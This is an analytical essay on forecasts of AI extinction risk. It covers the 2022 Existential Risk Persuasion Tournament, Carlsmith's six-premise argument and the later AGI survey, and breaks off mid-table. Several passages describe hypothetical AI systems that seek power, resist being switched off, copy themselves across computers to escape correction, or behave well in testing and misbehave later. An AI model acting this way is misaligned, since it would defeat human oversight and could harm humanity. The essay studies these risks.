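# Superforecaster Estimates of AI Extinction Risk: The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the Six-Premise Elicitation

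## The six-premise argument and how to locate a forecaster's doubt

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity differ widely, and they are personal judgements because there are no past cases to count. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The superforecasters who took part (people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions) gave a median probability of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and the AI specialists gave 3%, according to the results published by Rose Hadshar and the institute. In a separate project, superforecasters at the firm Good Judgment gave a probability for each of the six premises of the argument in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

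Two forecasters can give the same low estimate, such as 0.4%, for different reasons. One may think that nobody will manage to build dangerous AI this century. Another may expect it within twenty years but trust governments to switch it off in time. They would disagree about nearly everything else, including which news should change their minds. Carlsmith's premises help to distinguish such forecasters because they can disagree about each premise separately.

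The superforecasters' reputation comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online and put the most accurate 2% each year into teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found that for two years running the top scorers did not slip back towards the average, as they would be expected to if they had just been lucky. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that about 70% kept their status from one year to the next. So the skill is real, but it was measured on mostly geopolitical questions that looked between a month and a year ahead. The organisers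 also chose questions for which a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. Extinction by 2100 is a different subject, much further ahead, and the probabilities in dispute are much smaller, so a good record on the IARPA questions is only weak evidence that someone can tell a 0.4% risk from a 3% one.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It plans agentically if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the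 program that plays the board game Go, plans in this sense, but its model covers only the game, so it is not an APS system.

The worry is that such a system will have objectives its designers did not intend and will seek power to achieve them. Designers would not have to program in this power-seeking. Money, computing resources and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so a planner that understands its situation has a reason to acquire them. Carlsmith cites a small precedent from OpenAI, whose researchers trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek. The researchers rewarded the agents only for hiding or finding, but the agents learned to seize and lock down nearby blocks and ramps because controlling them tended to help a team win.

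The full argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. Carlsmith attached a rough probability to each.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that will not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
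| High-Impact Failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last figure is Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%.

Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The table uses the rule that the chance of two things both happening equals the chance of one times the chance of the other given that the first has happened. If we picture a thousand possible futures, APS systems become feasible by 2070 in 650 of them. In 520 of those, there are also strong incentives to build them, and in 208, building aligned systems is also harder than building misaligned ones. About 135 of those also include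 a trillion dollars of damage, 54 also include the disempowerment of humanity, and 51 also include an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment applies only to the 135 futures in a thousand where alignment was difficult, companies or governments deployed the systems anyway, and any smaller accidents that came earlier did not stop them. He thought humanity would lose control in 54 of those futures, which put the overall chance of losing control by 2070 at about 5.4%. A forecaster who answers the Disempowerment question while picturing the institutions of an ordinary year will probably give too low a number. Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, the final estimate will then be too low as well.

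Carlsmith lists this among several hazards of the format. People also dislike giving probabilities close to 100%, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. The product is also only a lower bound, because a disaster could happen even if one of the premises is false. For instance, a system might break out of a laboratory without anyone having decided to deploy it. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is mildly reassuring at best, since he was trying to keep his answers consistent between the versions.

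Some reviewers objected to the structure of the argument itself. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's layout treats the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The researcher Nate Soares similarly objected that Carlsmith treats doom as needing many conditions to hold, when it may be more natural to see many separate roads to it. Suppose that survival requires four things to go right, and that each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones did. Then the chance of survival is only 41%. Moderate answers therefore produce a small risk if the premises are conditions for doom, but a large one if they are conditions for survival. Carlsmith replies that some outcomes really do need many things to happen, and that using fewer premises can hide this.

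The objection seems to me too strong if it is meant to show that the true probability must be high, but it is a good reason not to rely on the 5%. Carlsmith didn't rely on it either. His estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and when he filled in low-end and high-end values for every premise, the results ranged from 1% to 40%. By May 2022 his overall figure was above 10%. The six numbers in the table are from 2021.

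### Extinction, catastrophic risk and existential catastrophe

Carlsmith's last premise concerns existential catastrophe, a term the XPT's questions did not use. In the tournament, extinction meant a fall in the human population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Existential catastrophe is broader and vaguer than these population thresholds. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Carlsmith, loosely following him, means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically have.

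If AI systems took permanent control and kept eight billion people alive and comfortable but powerless, this would meet neither the XPT's threshold for catastrophe nor its threshold for extinction, yet Carlsmith would very probably call it an existential catastrophe. Conversely, a war that killed a billion people would count as a catastrophe in the XPT even if civilisation fully recovered. If ten thousand people survived on remote islands, that would rule out extinction as the XPT defined it but do little to rule out a permanent loss of human power.

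So the XPT's 0.38% and Carlsmith's 5% are probabilities of different outcomes by different dates, 2100 and 2070 respectively. Hadshar makes an even looser comparison, listing Carlsmith's running product after High-Impact Failures, about 14%, beside the XPT's figures for catastrophic risk, with a note that definitions may differ. The two thresholds are far apart, since Carlsmith's is a trillion dollars of damage and the XPT's is the death of a tenth of humanity. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, and the pandemic killed far less than a tenth of humanity.

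### Sorting the premises

Sorting the premises by subject helps identify the kind of doubt behind a low estimate. Timelines and Alignment Difficulty are technical premises about whether engineers can build such systems and make them safe. Incentives and High-Impact Failures are mainly about what people want to build and choose to deploy. Disempowerment is about whether humans stop the power-seeking before it becomes permanent. Catastrophe involves a value judgment, so a forecaster could expect AI to take over and still reject this premise, for example because they think the AI systems would create a good future.

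Carlsmith's chapters support the division between technical difficulty and deployment. He points out that if engineers had never learned to build reliable aeroplanes, people would avoid flying rather than crash constantly. Similarly, a household robot that kills cats will not sell. He worries about a system that performs superbly in testing and misbehaves later, in a world with many developers, some of them careless and all of them under pressure from competitors. The number of developers, their carelessness and the pressure on them depend on markets and institutions, and someone could be very pessimistic about alignment research but optimistic about these conditions.

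Carlsmith also treats correction separately. A laboratory that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down, but this is much harder if the system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. He expects early failures in weak systems to act as warnings, and thinks serious incidents could lead to recalls, new laws or even global bans. But he also notes that scientists had warned about climate change for decades without governments solving it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) groups Disempowerment and Catastrophe together as existential consequences. Keeping them separate is better for locating a forecaster's doubt, because Disempowerment is a prediction about events and Catastrophe is largely a question of moral philosophy.

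The sorting is not clean, though, least of all for Alignment Difficulty. The premise compares safe systems with unsafe ones that are still "superficially attractive to deploy", and how attractive a system looks depends on the buyer as well as the engineering. When Carlsmith explains his 40%, he mentions regulation, liability and public backlash, all of which make risky systems less attractive. A forecaster could therefore give this "technical" premise a low probability despite thinking alignment was nearly impossible, if they also thought no company would deploy a system it could not trust.

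High-Impact Failures is just as mixed, since Carlsmith gives three different kinds of reason why it might be false. Developers might have responded properly to earlier warnings, which is a form of correction. The systems might have limited capabilities or short time horizons, which is technical. Or the people in charge might avoid such a damaging mistake out of self-interest, which is the only reason directly about deployment. Even Incentives is partly technical, because most of Carlsmith's 20% doubt about it comes from the possibility that collections of specialised tools will do the work without agentic planning. Whether humans can correct a failure also depends on how capable the AI is, as well as on how well they respond.

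### Measuring where the doubt lies

Log shares are a simple way to measure how much each premise contributes. A made-up example with two factors is enough to show how they work.

Anna and Ben are estimating the chance that a small studio's new game will be a hit next year. The studio has to finish the game, and the game has to sell. Anna gives 80% for finishing and 50% for selling if finished, so her estimate is 40%. Ben gives 40% and 12.5%, so his is 5%. Which factor explains the difference?

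Subtracting Ben's answers from Anna's is misleading. They are 40 points apart on finishing and 37.5 points apart on selling, which makes finishing look slightly more important. Changing one answer at a time doesn't settle which matters more either, because the result depends on the order. If Anna adopts Ben's view on finishing first, her estimate drops from 40% to 20%, and his view on selling then lowers it to 5%, so finishing accounts for 20 of the 35 points. If she adopts his view on selling first, her estimate drops to 10%, and finishing accounts for only 5 points.

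Ratios avoid the problem. Anna's estimate is eight times Ben's: she is twice as high on finishing and four times as high on selling, and 2 × 4 = 8. Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition. In doublings, the gap is three, of which finishing supplies one and selling two. So the log share of finishing is one third and that of selling is two thirds, whatever the order. In general:

log share of a factor = log(Anna's factor ÷ Ben's factor) ÷ log(Anna's product ÷ Ben's product)

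A share can be negative. Suppose Clara gives 20% for finishing and 50% for selling, for an estimate of 10%, twice Ben's. Ben is more optimistic than she is about finishing, so that factor has a share of −100%, and selling has a share of 200%. The selling share exceeds 100% because Ben's pessimism about selling has to offset his optimism about finishing before it can make his estimate lower than Clara's.

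The same method can show why one person's estimate is low, by comparing it with that of someone who is certain of every premise. On Carlsmith's numbers, Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment each account for 30.9% of the distance between 100% and his 5%. Timelines and High-Impact Failures account for 14.5% each, Incentives for 7.5% and Catastrophe for 1.7%. When the premises are grouped by subject, the technical steps account for 45%, incentives and deployment for 22%, correction for 31% and values for 2%. These shares depend on how the premises are grouped. If High-Impact Failures counts as correction instead of deployment, the correction share rises to 45%, equal to that of the technical steps.

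The reasons an estimate is low can differ from the reasons it is lower than someone else's. Suppose a reader accepts all of Carlsmith's numbers except the one for Disempowerment, which she puts at 4% instead of 40%. Her estimate is about 0.5%, a tenth of his, and her answer on that premise explains the entire gap. But it explains only 61% of why her estimate is low. The technical premises account for another 26%, because she shares his doubts about them. If she became certain of both, her estimate would rise to about 2%.

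The method identifies which premise a forecaster doubts but not why, and for a premise as mixed as High-Impact Failures, many reasons remain possible. There is also no point in using it on small differences between forecasts. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, the researcher Rohin Shah described putting his own numbers into Carlsmith's argument before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, decided he had been too low on the fourth premise, and moved to about 4%. He attributed the remaining difference mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies, and called it tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. That seems right, since Carlsmith's own estimate could change tenfold with his mood.

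Superforecasters' and AI specialists' estimates of AI extinction risk in the XPT differed by a factor of about eight. The tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction, so this gap can't be broken down by premise. Evidence about those forecasters' doubts has to come from the arguments they wrote and a survey they took afterwards.

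## The 2022 tournament: design, numbers and the gap with domain experts

The 0.38% and 3% estimates come from a tournament that lasted four months and covered 59 questions, many of them unrelated to AI. Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger applied for funding in the summer of 2021. Covid-19 had made people think about pandemics, and Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his own probabilities for each threat to humanity. Karger explains in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that many people cited Ord's table, but it contained one philosopher's estimates, and other published figures used definitions too different to compare. The organisers spent about six months writing precise questions so that everyone would forecast the same thing.

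Hadshar's post for the institute lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Williams's companion post, also for the institute, reverses those numbers. Williams must be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, more than Hadshar's total. The tournament's working paper also lists 80 experts: 32 AI specialists, 15 people who study long-run risks in general, 12 specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate.

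The tournament had four stages. Participants first made individual forecasts without seeing anyone else's. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) describes the third stage, in which each superforecaster team merged with an expert team and the members argued again before revising their individual forecasts. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to update.

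Participants had to explain their numerical forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on who had contributed the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as AI progress and the state of democracy.

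### Reciprocal scoring

The organisers' proposal, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, called for a new generation of tournaments that would still hold people accountable for short-term accuracy. For the shorter-run questions, the organisers set aside money to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a scoring rule under which people do best on average by reporting what they really believe.

For dates after 2030, outcomes would be known too late to determine bonuses, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other groups' forecasts. Each participant gave their own probability and separate predictions of the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts.

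Suppose Maya thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100. She predicts that the median estimate will be 2% among superforecasters and 8% among experts. Tom thinks the chance is 0.1%, and he predicts medians of 0.5% and 4%. If the medians turn out to be 0.4% and 3%, Tom gets the better score because both of his predictions were closer; neither person's own estimate of the risk affects the score.

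This encourages accuracy only if participants trust the group they are predicting. If Maya expects superforecasters to get close to the truth, her best guess at their answer is also her best guess at the truth, so she has a reason to think hard about AI. If she expects them to be badly wrong, she should predict their mistake. Karger gives the example of being asked what a random person in New York City thinks about a very complex topic. The answer that scores best might be 50%, whatever the truth is.

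One experiment gives the method some support. Karger and his collaborators gave 1,500 members of the public a set of short-run questions. They offered a third of them no reward, paid a third for accuracy, and paid a third for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid group. But superforecasters have a good record on short-run questions, so the experiment is weak evidence about forecasts for 2100.

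The headline figures for 2050 and 2100 are the participants' own estimates, and no money depended on them. Hadshar lists incentives among the XPT's advantages over ordinary surveys, but on the long-run questions the incentives applied only to predictions of other people's estimates.

### The forecasts

All of these figures are medians. The experts here are the AI specialists, 30 of whom answered on catastrophe and 29 on extinction.

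| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe (over 10% of humans die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. The superforecasters also place more of the century's extinction risk after 2050, about 92% compared with the specialists' 63%.

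The medians in the table suggest that, for 2100, the groups disagree mainly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and less about how hard it would be to kill the last few thousand people. The superforecasters' extinction figure for 2100 is 18% of their catastrophe figure, and the specialists' is 25%. On a log scale, 84% of the gap on extinction comes from the chance of a catastrophe and 16% from the chance that it becomes an extinction. For 2050 the split is closer to half and half. Dividing one median by another is a rough method, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other.

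Estimates also varied enormously around the medians. The highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about a hundred billion times the lowest one above zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between five and eight superforecasters answered zero on each of four extinction questions. Most of the AI specialists gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty. Many superforecasters would therefore reject their group's median of 0.38% as far too high or far too low.

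The medians differ by only 2.6 percentage points, but the gap matters more in a cost-benefit analysis, where multiplying each probability by the harm of extinction gives answers that differ by a factor of eight. Clancy faced a similar problem when he used the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe to ask whether faster science is worth its dangers. His results depended heavily on which group he believed. He called the forecasts the gold standard for estimating such risks, but warned that they were not necessarily correct.

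The superforecasters' forecasts for other risks help put their AI figures in context.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Non-anthropogenic (asteroids and the like) | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% |

The pathogen figures come from a survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that discussing those risks in the main event might spread dangerous information. Participants forecast each cause and the total separately, so the rows don't have to add up to the total. The listed causes of extinction add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% total.

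Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely to kill almost everyone. So they did not dismiss AI as a danger. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The one exception was in the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters divided $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on catastrophic risks and gave the most to nuclear risk, with AI second.

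The groups also disagreed about risks other than AI. Across all causes, experts gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, against the superforecasters' 1%, and a 20% chance of catastrophe, against 9%. Nuclear specialists gave a 0.5% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons, about seven times the superforecasters' figure, so the relative gap is almost as large as the one on AI. But the two groups nearly agreed on extinction from non-anthropogenic causes, at about 0.004%. Karger takes this to mean that experts don't give higher numbers for everything. Astronomers and geologists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and the disagreement largely disappears where such a record exists.

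People who were worried about one risk also tended to be worried about the others. Some critics thought this showed that general optimism or pessimism was influencing the answers. Karger replied that it might reflect a reasonable belief about how fragile the world is, or an expectation that AI will make biological and nuclear dangers worse. He added that it's impossible to tell from the data whether these explanations or bias are responsible. If a general belief in the world's resilience explains many of the low forecasts, some superforecasters may have given a low forecast for AI without having strong opinions about AI in particular.

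### The best reciprocal scorers

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, as measured by their reciprocal scores, tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI specialists gave 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all the specialists. Their median for AI catastrophe was 3%, compared with 12% for all the specialists.

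The superforecasters' better reciprocal scores are evidence for their lower risk estimates if such scores track accuracy about the distant future, but there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Superforecasters scored better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. As Hadshar points out, superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. They can probably predict one another's answers whether or not those answers are right.

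People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone who puts extinction at 20% may guess too high for everyone else and get a poor score, even if the 20% is correct. This could explain why the most worried participants did badly. It doesn't explain why the best-scoring superforecasters were so far below their own group's median, since it implies that people near the middle should have done best. The superforecasters' result is therefore still slight evidence for low estimates. The specialists' result is much weaker evidence, because the top fifth of them was five people, so the median of 0.24% is one person's forecast.

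### Why the groups barely moved

In their private forecasts at the start of the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.5% and the AI specialists' was 6%. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the specialists' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Both medians fell, so the gap narrowed only because the specialists' fell further.

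Karger puts little weight even on this convergence. The change passes a conventional test of statistical significance only if the forecasts are independent, and the forecasters had been talking to one another for months. News about AI safety during the summer may also have reassured the specialists. About 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and Karger accepts that this makes changes over time hard to interpret. He is less worried about the final figures, because the people who stayed didn't change their minds much, and he suspects that those who left wouldn't have either.

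*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests a psychological explanation for why participants failed to change each other's forecasts over four months. They may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and done so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they would never be proved wrong. Their failure to move each other would be more puzzling if they had been ideal Bayesian reasoners, who adjust their probabilities to fit each new piece of evidence. In support of this explanation, the paper reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and that they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

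This is plausible, but other explanations fit the evidence about as well. Someone who expects AI to improve at an ordinary pace for a few years and then very quickly will give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 without being biased. Karger himself told Rodriguez and Harris that it's very hard to tell a flat line from an exponential curve near its beginning. The two findings also concern only the people who believed the risk was high. The superforecasters changed their minds just as little and could have been looking for confirmation too.

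A more mundane explanation is that the debates were not very good. They took place in writing on an online platform, and the organisers did not require calls or steer people towards the source of a disagreement. Karger describes an exchange in which an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion, and the two argued without making progress. One superforecaster thought the discussions had reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. The same participant thought that 59 questions were too many for people to give each one enough attention. Another participant said that by the time the teams merged, people had already been taking part for months, and they were no longer required to post.

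Karger also saw more productive conversations, in which people changed their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked. The lack of convergence is weaker evidence of deep disagreement than "four months of debate" suggests, because participants must have spent much less time than that on AI extinction.

### Wording and anchors

In a survey of the public run alongside the tournament, the organisers asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction by 2100. The median answers were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI, both between the superforecasters' and experts' figures.

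The organisers then asked people from the same sample again, this time first showing them ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". Their median for AI extinction was now 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than 2%. Their median for extinction from any cause was 1 in 15 million.

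It isn't clear which set of answers to believe. The second survey both changed the format and added the examples, so we can't tell how much each change mattered. Karger suspects that most people have little feel for the difference between 2% and one in 300,000, and that examples help. He demonstrated this by asking Rodriguez for the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million, then one in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true figure is about one in 50,000.

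But examples can also act as anchors. When the organisers removed the lowest examples from the list, several respondents picked the lowest one that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was tiny, in which case their exact numbers are close to meaningless.

By the time of the 2024 interview, nobody had repeated the experiment on superforecasters or experts. One of the institute's employees, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The tournament's results give this some support, because both groups gave very small numbers even when answering in percentages and without the list of examples. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, and both groups put the chance of non-anthropogenic extinction at about one in 25,000.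 A sixfold or tenfold effect of wording is still quite possible, and would be about as large as the gap between the groups.

The tournament's background material may also have anchored forecasts. For the AI questions, it listed seven earlier estimates and survey results, of which four were 5% and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. One participant, who put the probability of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar estimate as the most pessimistic respectable opinions and hadn't wanted to go above them. Another thought that perhaps an eighth of his group had copied Carlsmith's forecast and substituted their own numbers.

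Both groups saw the same list, so it can't explain the gap between them unless it swayed the experts more. But it does undermine any claim that the specialists' initial 6% independently confirmed Carlsmith's 5%. The list could also have raised the superforecasters' estimates, in which case they would have been below 0.38% without it.

### Who took part

The organisers recruited experts by contacting university departments, industry laboratories, think tanks and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied, and analysts selected those with the most expertise, based on publications and work history. Karger calls the group a convenience sample, meaning that it consists of people who were available and interested and doesn't represent AI researchers in general.

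About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider extinction from AI a leading problem. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. These figures cover all 80 experts, so the shares among the 32 AI specialists could be higher or lower.

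The gap is hard to interpret because people who already believe that AI might kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying the danger and to spend months on a tournament about it. The experts' 3% estimate may therefore overstate what a typical AI researcher would have said. But people also learn about a risk by working on it, so the experts could have given higher estimates because they knew more.

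Selection could also have worked in the opposite direction. Karger says that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined to join because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and didn't expect to enjoy the questions, so those who did join may have been more worried than their peers. Karger is also reassured that the experts' numbers resemble those in earlier surveys, but this is less reassuring than it might seem, because those surveys relied on volunteers too. Only 17% of those contacted for a large 2022 survey of AI researchers replied.

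The harshest complaints came from participants who commented on the writer Scott Alexander's post about the results. One said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that a teammate thought human extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. He added that the organisers had apparently counted him as a superforecaster, though he said "I'm really not". Another remembered people giving an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. One forecaster estimated that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future.

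These are anecdotes from a few self-selected people, and a median is fairly robust to a few absurd answers. If ten of the 88 superforecasters had given nonsense answers, the median would have moved by at most a few places in the ranking. Careless answers are a bigger problem if they were common, or if the organisers applied the label "superforecaster" loosely, because the argument for trusting the 0.38% depends on the forecasters' skill.

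Alexander raised a different doubt about that skill. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but OpenAI's GPT-4 had probably already cost around $60 million. The experts' figure was $65 million. Karger expected both figures to prove too low, and the superforecasters' to be further off. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so misses like this one don't settle who is right about extinction.

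Karger replies that the complaints about effort could be made about any study of this kind. He thinks the XPT got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than earlier studies of these risks had. He saw both careful and careless arguments from every group. Some exchanges were excellent, and others reminded him of "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". If he ran the tournament again, he would ask fewer questions, give the debates more structure and draw the experts from a well-defined population.

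## Which steps the tournament's forecasters doubted

After the forecasting closed, the organisers ran a survey between November 2022 and February 2023 on how likely extinction would be if very capable AI arrived by 2070. The answers give some indication of which steps the forecasters doubted. So do the rationales each team wrote during the tournament, which summarise its members' arguments for higher and lower forecasts.

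### Extinction risk if AGI arrives

The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly as such systems would. It defined transformative AI purely by economic growth, requiring world output in some year to exceed the previous record by more than 15%. Hadshar gives the median answers.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Ratio |
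|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with nothing assumed | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The first row contains the tournament forecasts of only the 78 superforecasters and 21 specialists who also answered the survey, so it differs from the headline figures of 0.38% and 3%. The specialists' other answers come from 23 people.

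If AGI is assumed to arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate increases 4.4-fold and the specialists' threefold, so the ratio between the groups falls from 8.9 to 6. On a log scale, that removes log(8.9 ÷ 6) ÷ log(8.9), or about 18%, of the gap. That share of the disagreement seems to be about whether AGI will arrive by 2070, and the rest is about what would happen if it did.

The superforecasters' own figure leads to a similar conclusion. Asked to assume that machines could do everyone's job by 2070, the median superforecaster still gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving the century. That assumption raised the estimated extinction risk from 0.225% to 1%, about 24% of the distance to certainty on a log scale. The survey can't show which of the later steps explain the superforecasters' confidence in survival.

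Assuming transformative AI instead reduces the ratio to 3, which removes about half of the log gap. The ratio is lower than in the AGI case only because the specialists gave 6% if AGI arrives but 3% if transformative AI does. The superforecasters gave 1% in both cases, so the smaller gap doesn't show that doubts about transformative AI explain half of their scepticism. The specialists' lower figure may result from the definition of transformative AI, which requires a year of record growth. If AI killed everyone soon after it learned to do their jobs, that year might never come, so assuming it does rules out some of the fastest disasters.

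The answers for 2200 suggest that the groups also disagree about timing. Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 triples the superforecasters' figure but raises the specialists' only from 6% to 7%. Of the total risk by 2200, the superforecasters therefore put two thirds after 2100, and the specialists only a seventh. The ratio between the two groups' figures drops to 2.3 with the later deadline, so more than half of the disagreement that remained after assuming AGI was about whether extinction would come within a few decades or later.

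These shares are only rough, because medians don't combine the way one person's probabilities do. Suppose Priya gives AGI a 10% chance and extinction a 20% chance if AGI arrives, for a product of 2%. Jonas gives 20% and 0.1%, for a product of 0.02%. Elena gives 80% and 2%, for a product of 1.6%. The median answers to the two questions are 20% and 2%, which multiply to 0.4%, a figure nobody in the group believes. The median of the three products is 1.6%, four times as high.

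The superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, and 13% of 1% is 0.13%. That leaves about 0.1% for futures in which AGI arrives later or never, which is reasonable. But their median for transformative AI was only 3.8%, and 3.8% of 1% is 0.038%, about a sixth of their total. Taken literally, this means most of the risk of extinction from AI comes from futures in which the economy hasn't taken off by 2070. Some superforecasters may believe that, but it could also be a side effect of combining different people's answers.

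Small changes in the answers would also change the shares a lot. People like round numbers, and 1% is a natural answer from someone who thinks a risk is small. If the superforecasters' median had been 0.7% instead of 1%, the assumption of AGI would have removed only 2% of the gap. If it had been 1.4%, the assumption would have removed 33%.

The wording of the question is a more serious problem. The tournament asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. The survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, told people to assume AGI and then asked for "the probability of human extinction", without mentioning the cause. In the tournament, superforecasters had given a 1% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, and experts of all kinds had given 6%. The survey medians assuming AGI were the same, 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI specialists. If people answered the survey question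 literally, assuming AGI may not have raised their estimate of the total risk. Most of them probably understood that the question was about AI, but if some didn't, the fourfold rise in the superforecasters' figure is partly an artefact of the wording.

### When they expected AGI

The 13% chance of AGI by 2070 is hard to reconcile with what superforecasters said in the tournament itself. The medians below come from Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

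| Question | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| The same by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Year in which one system passes four tests of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
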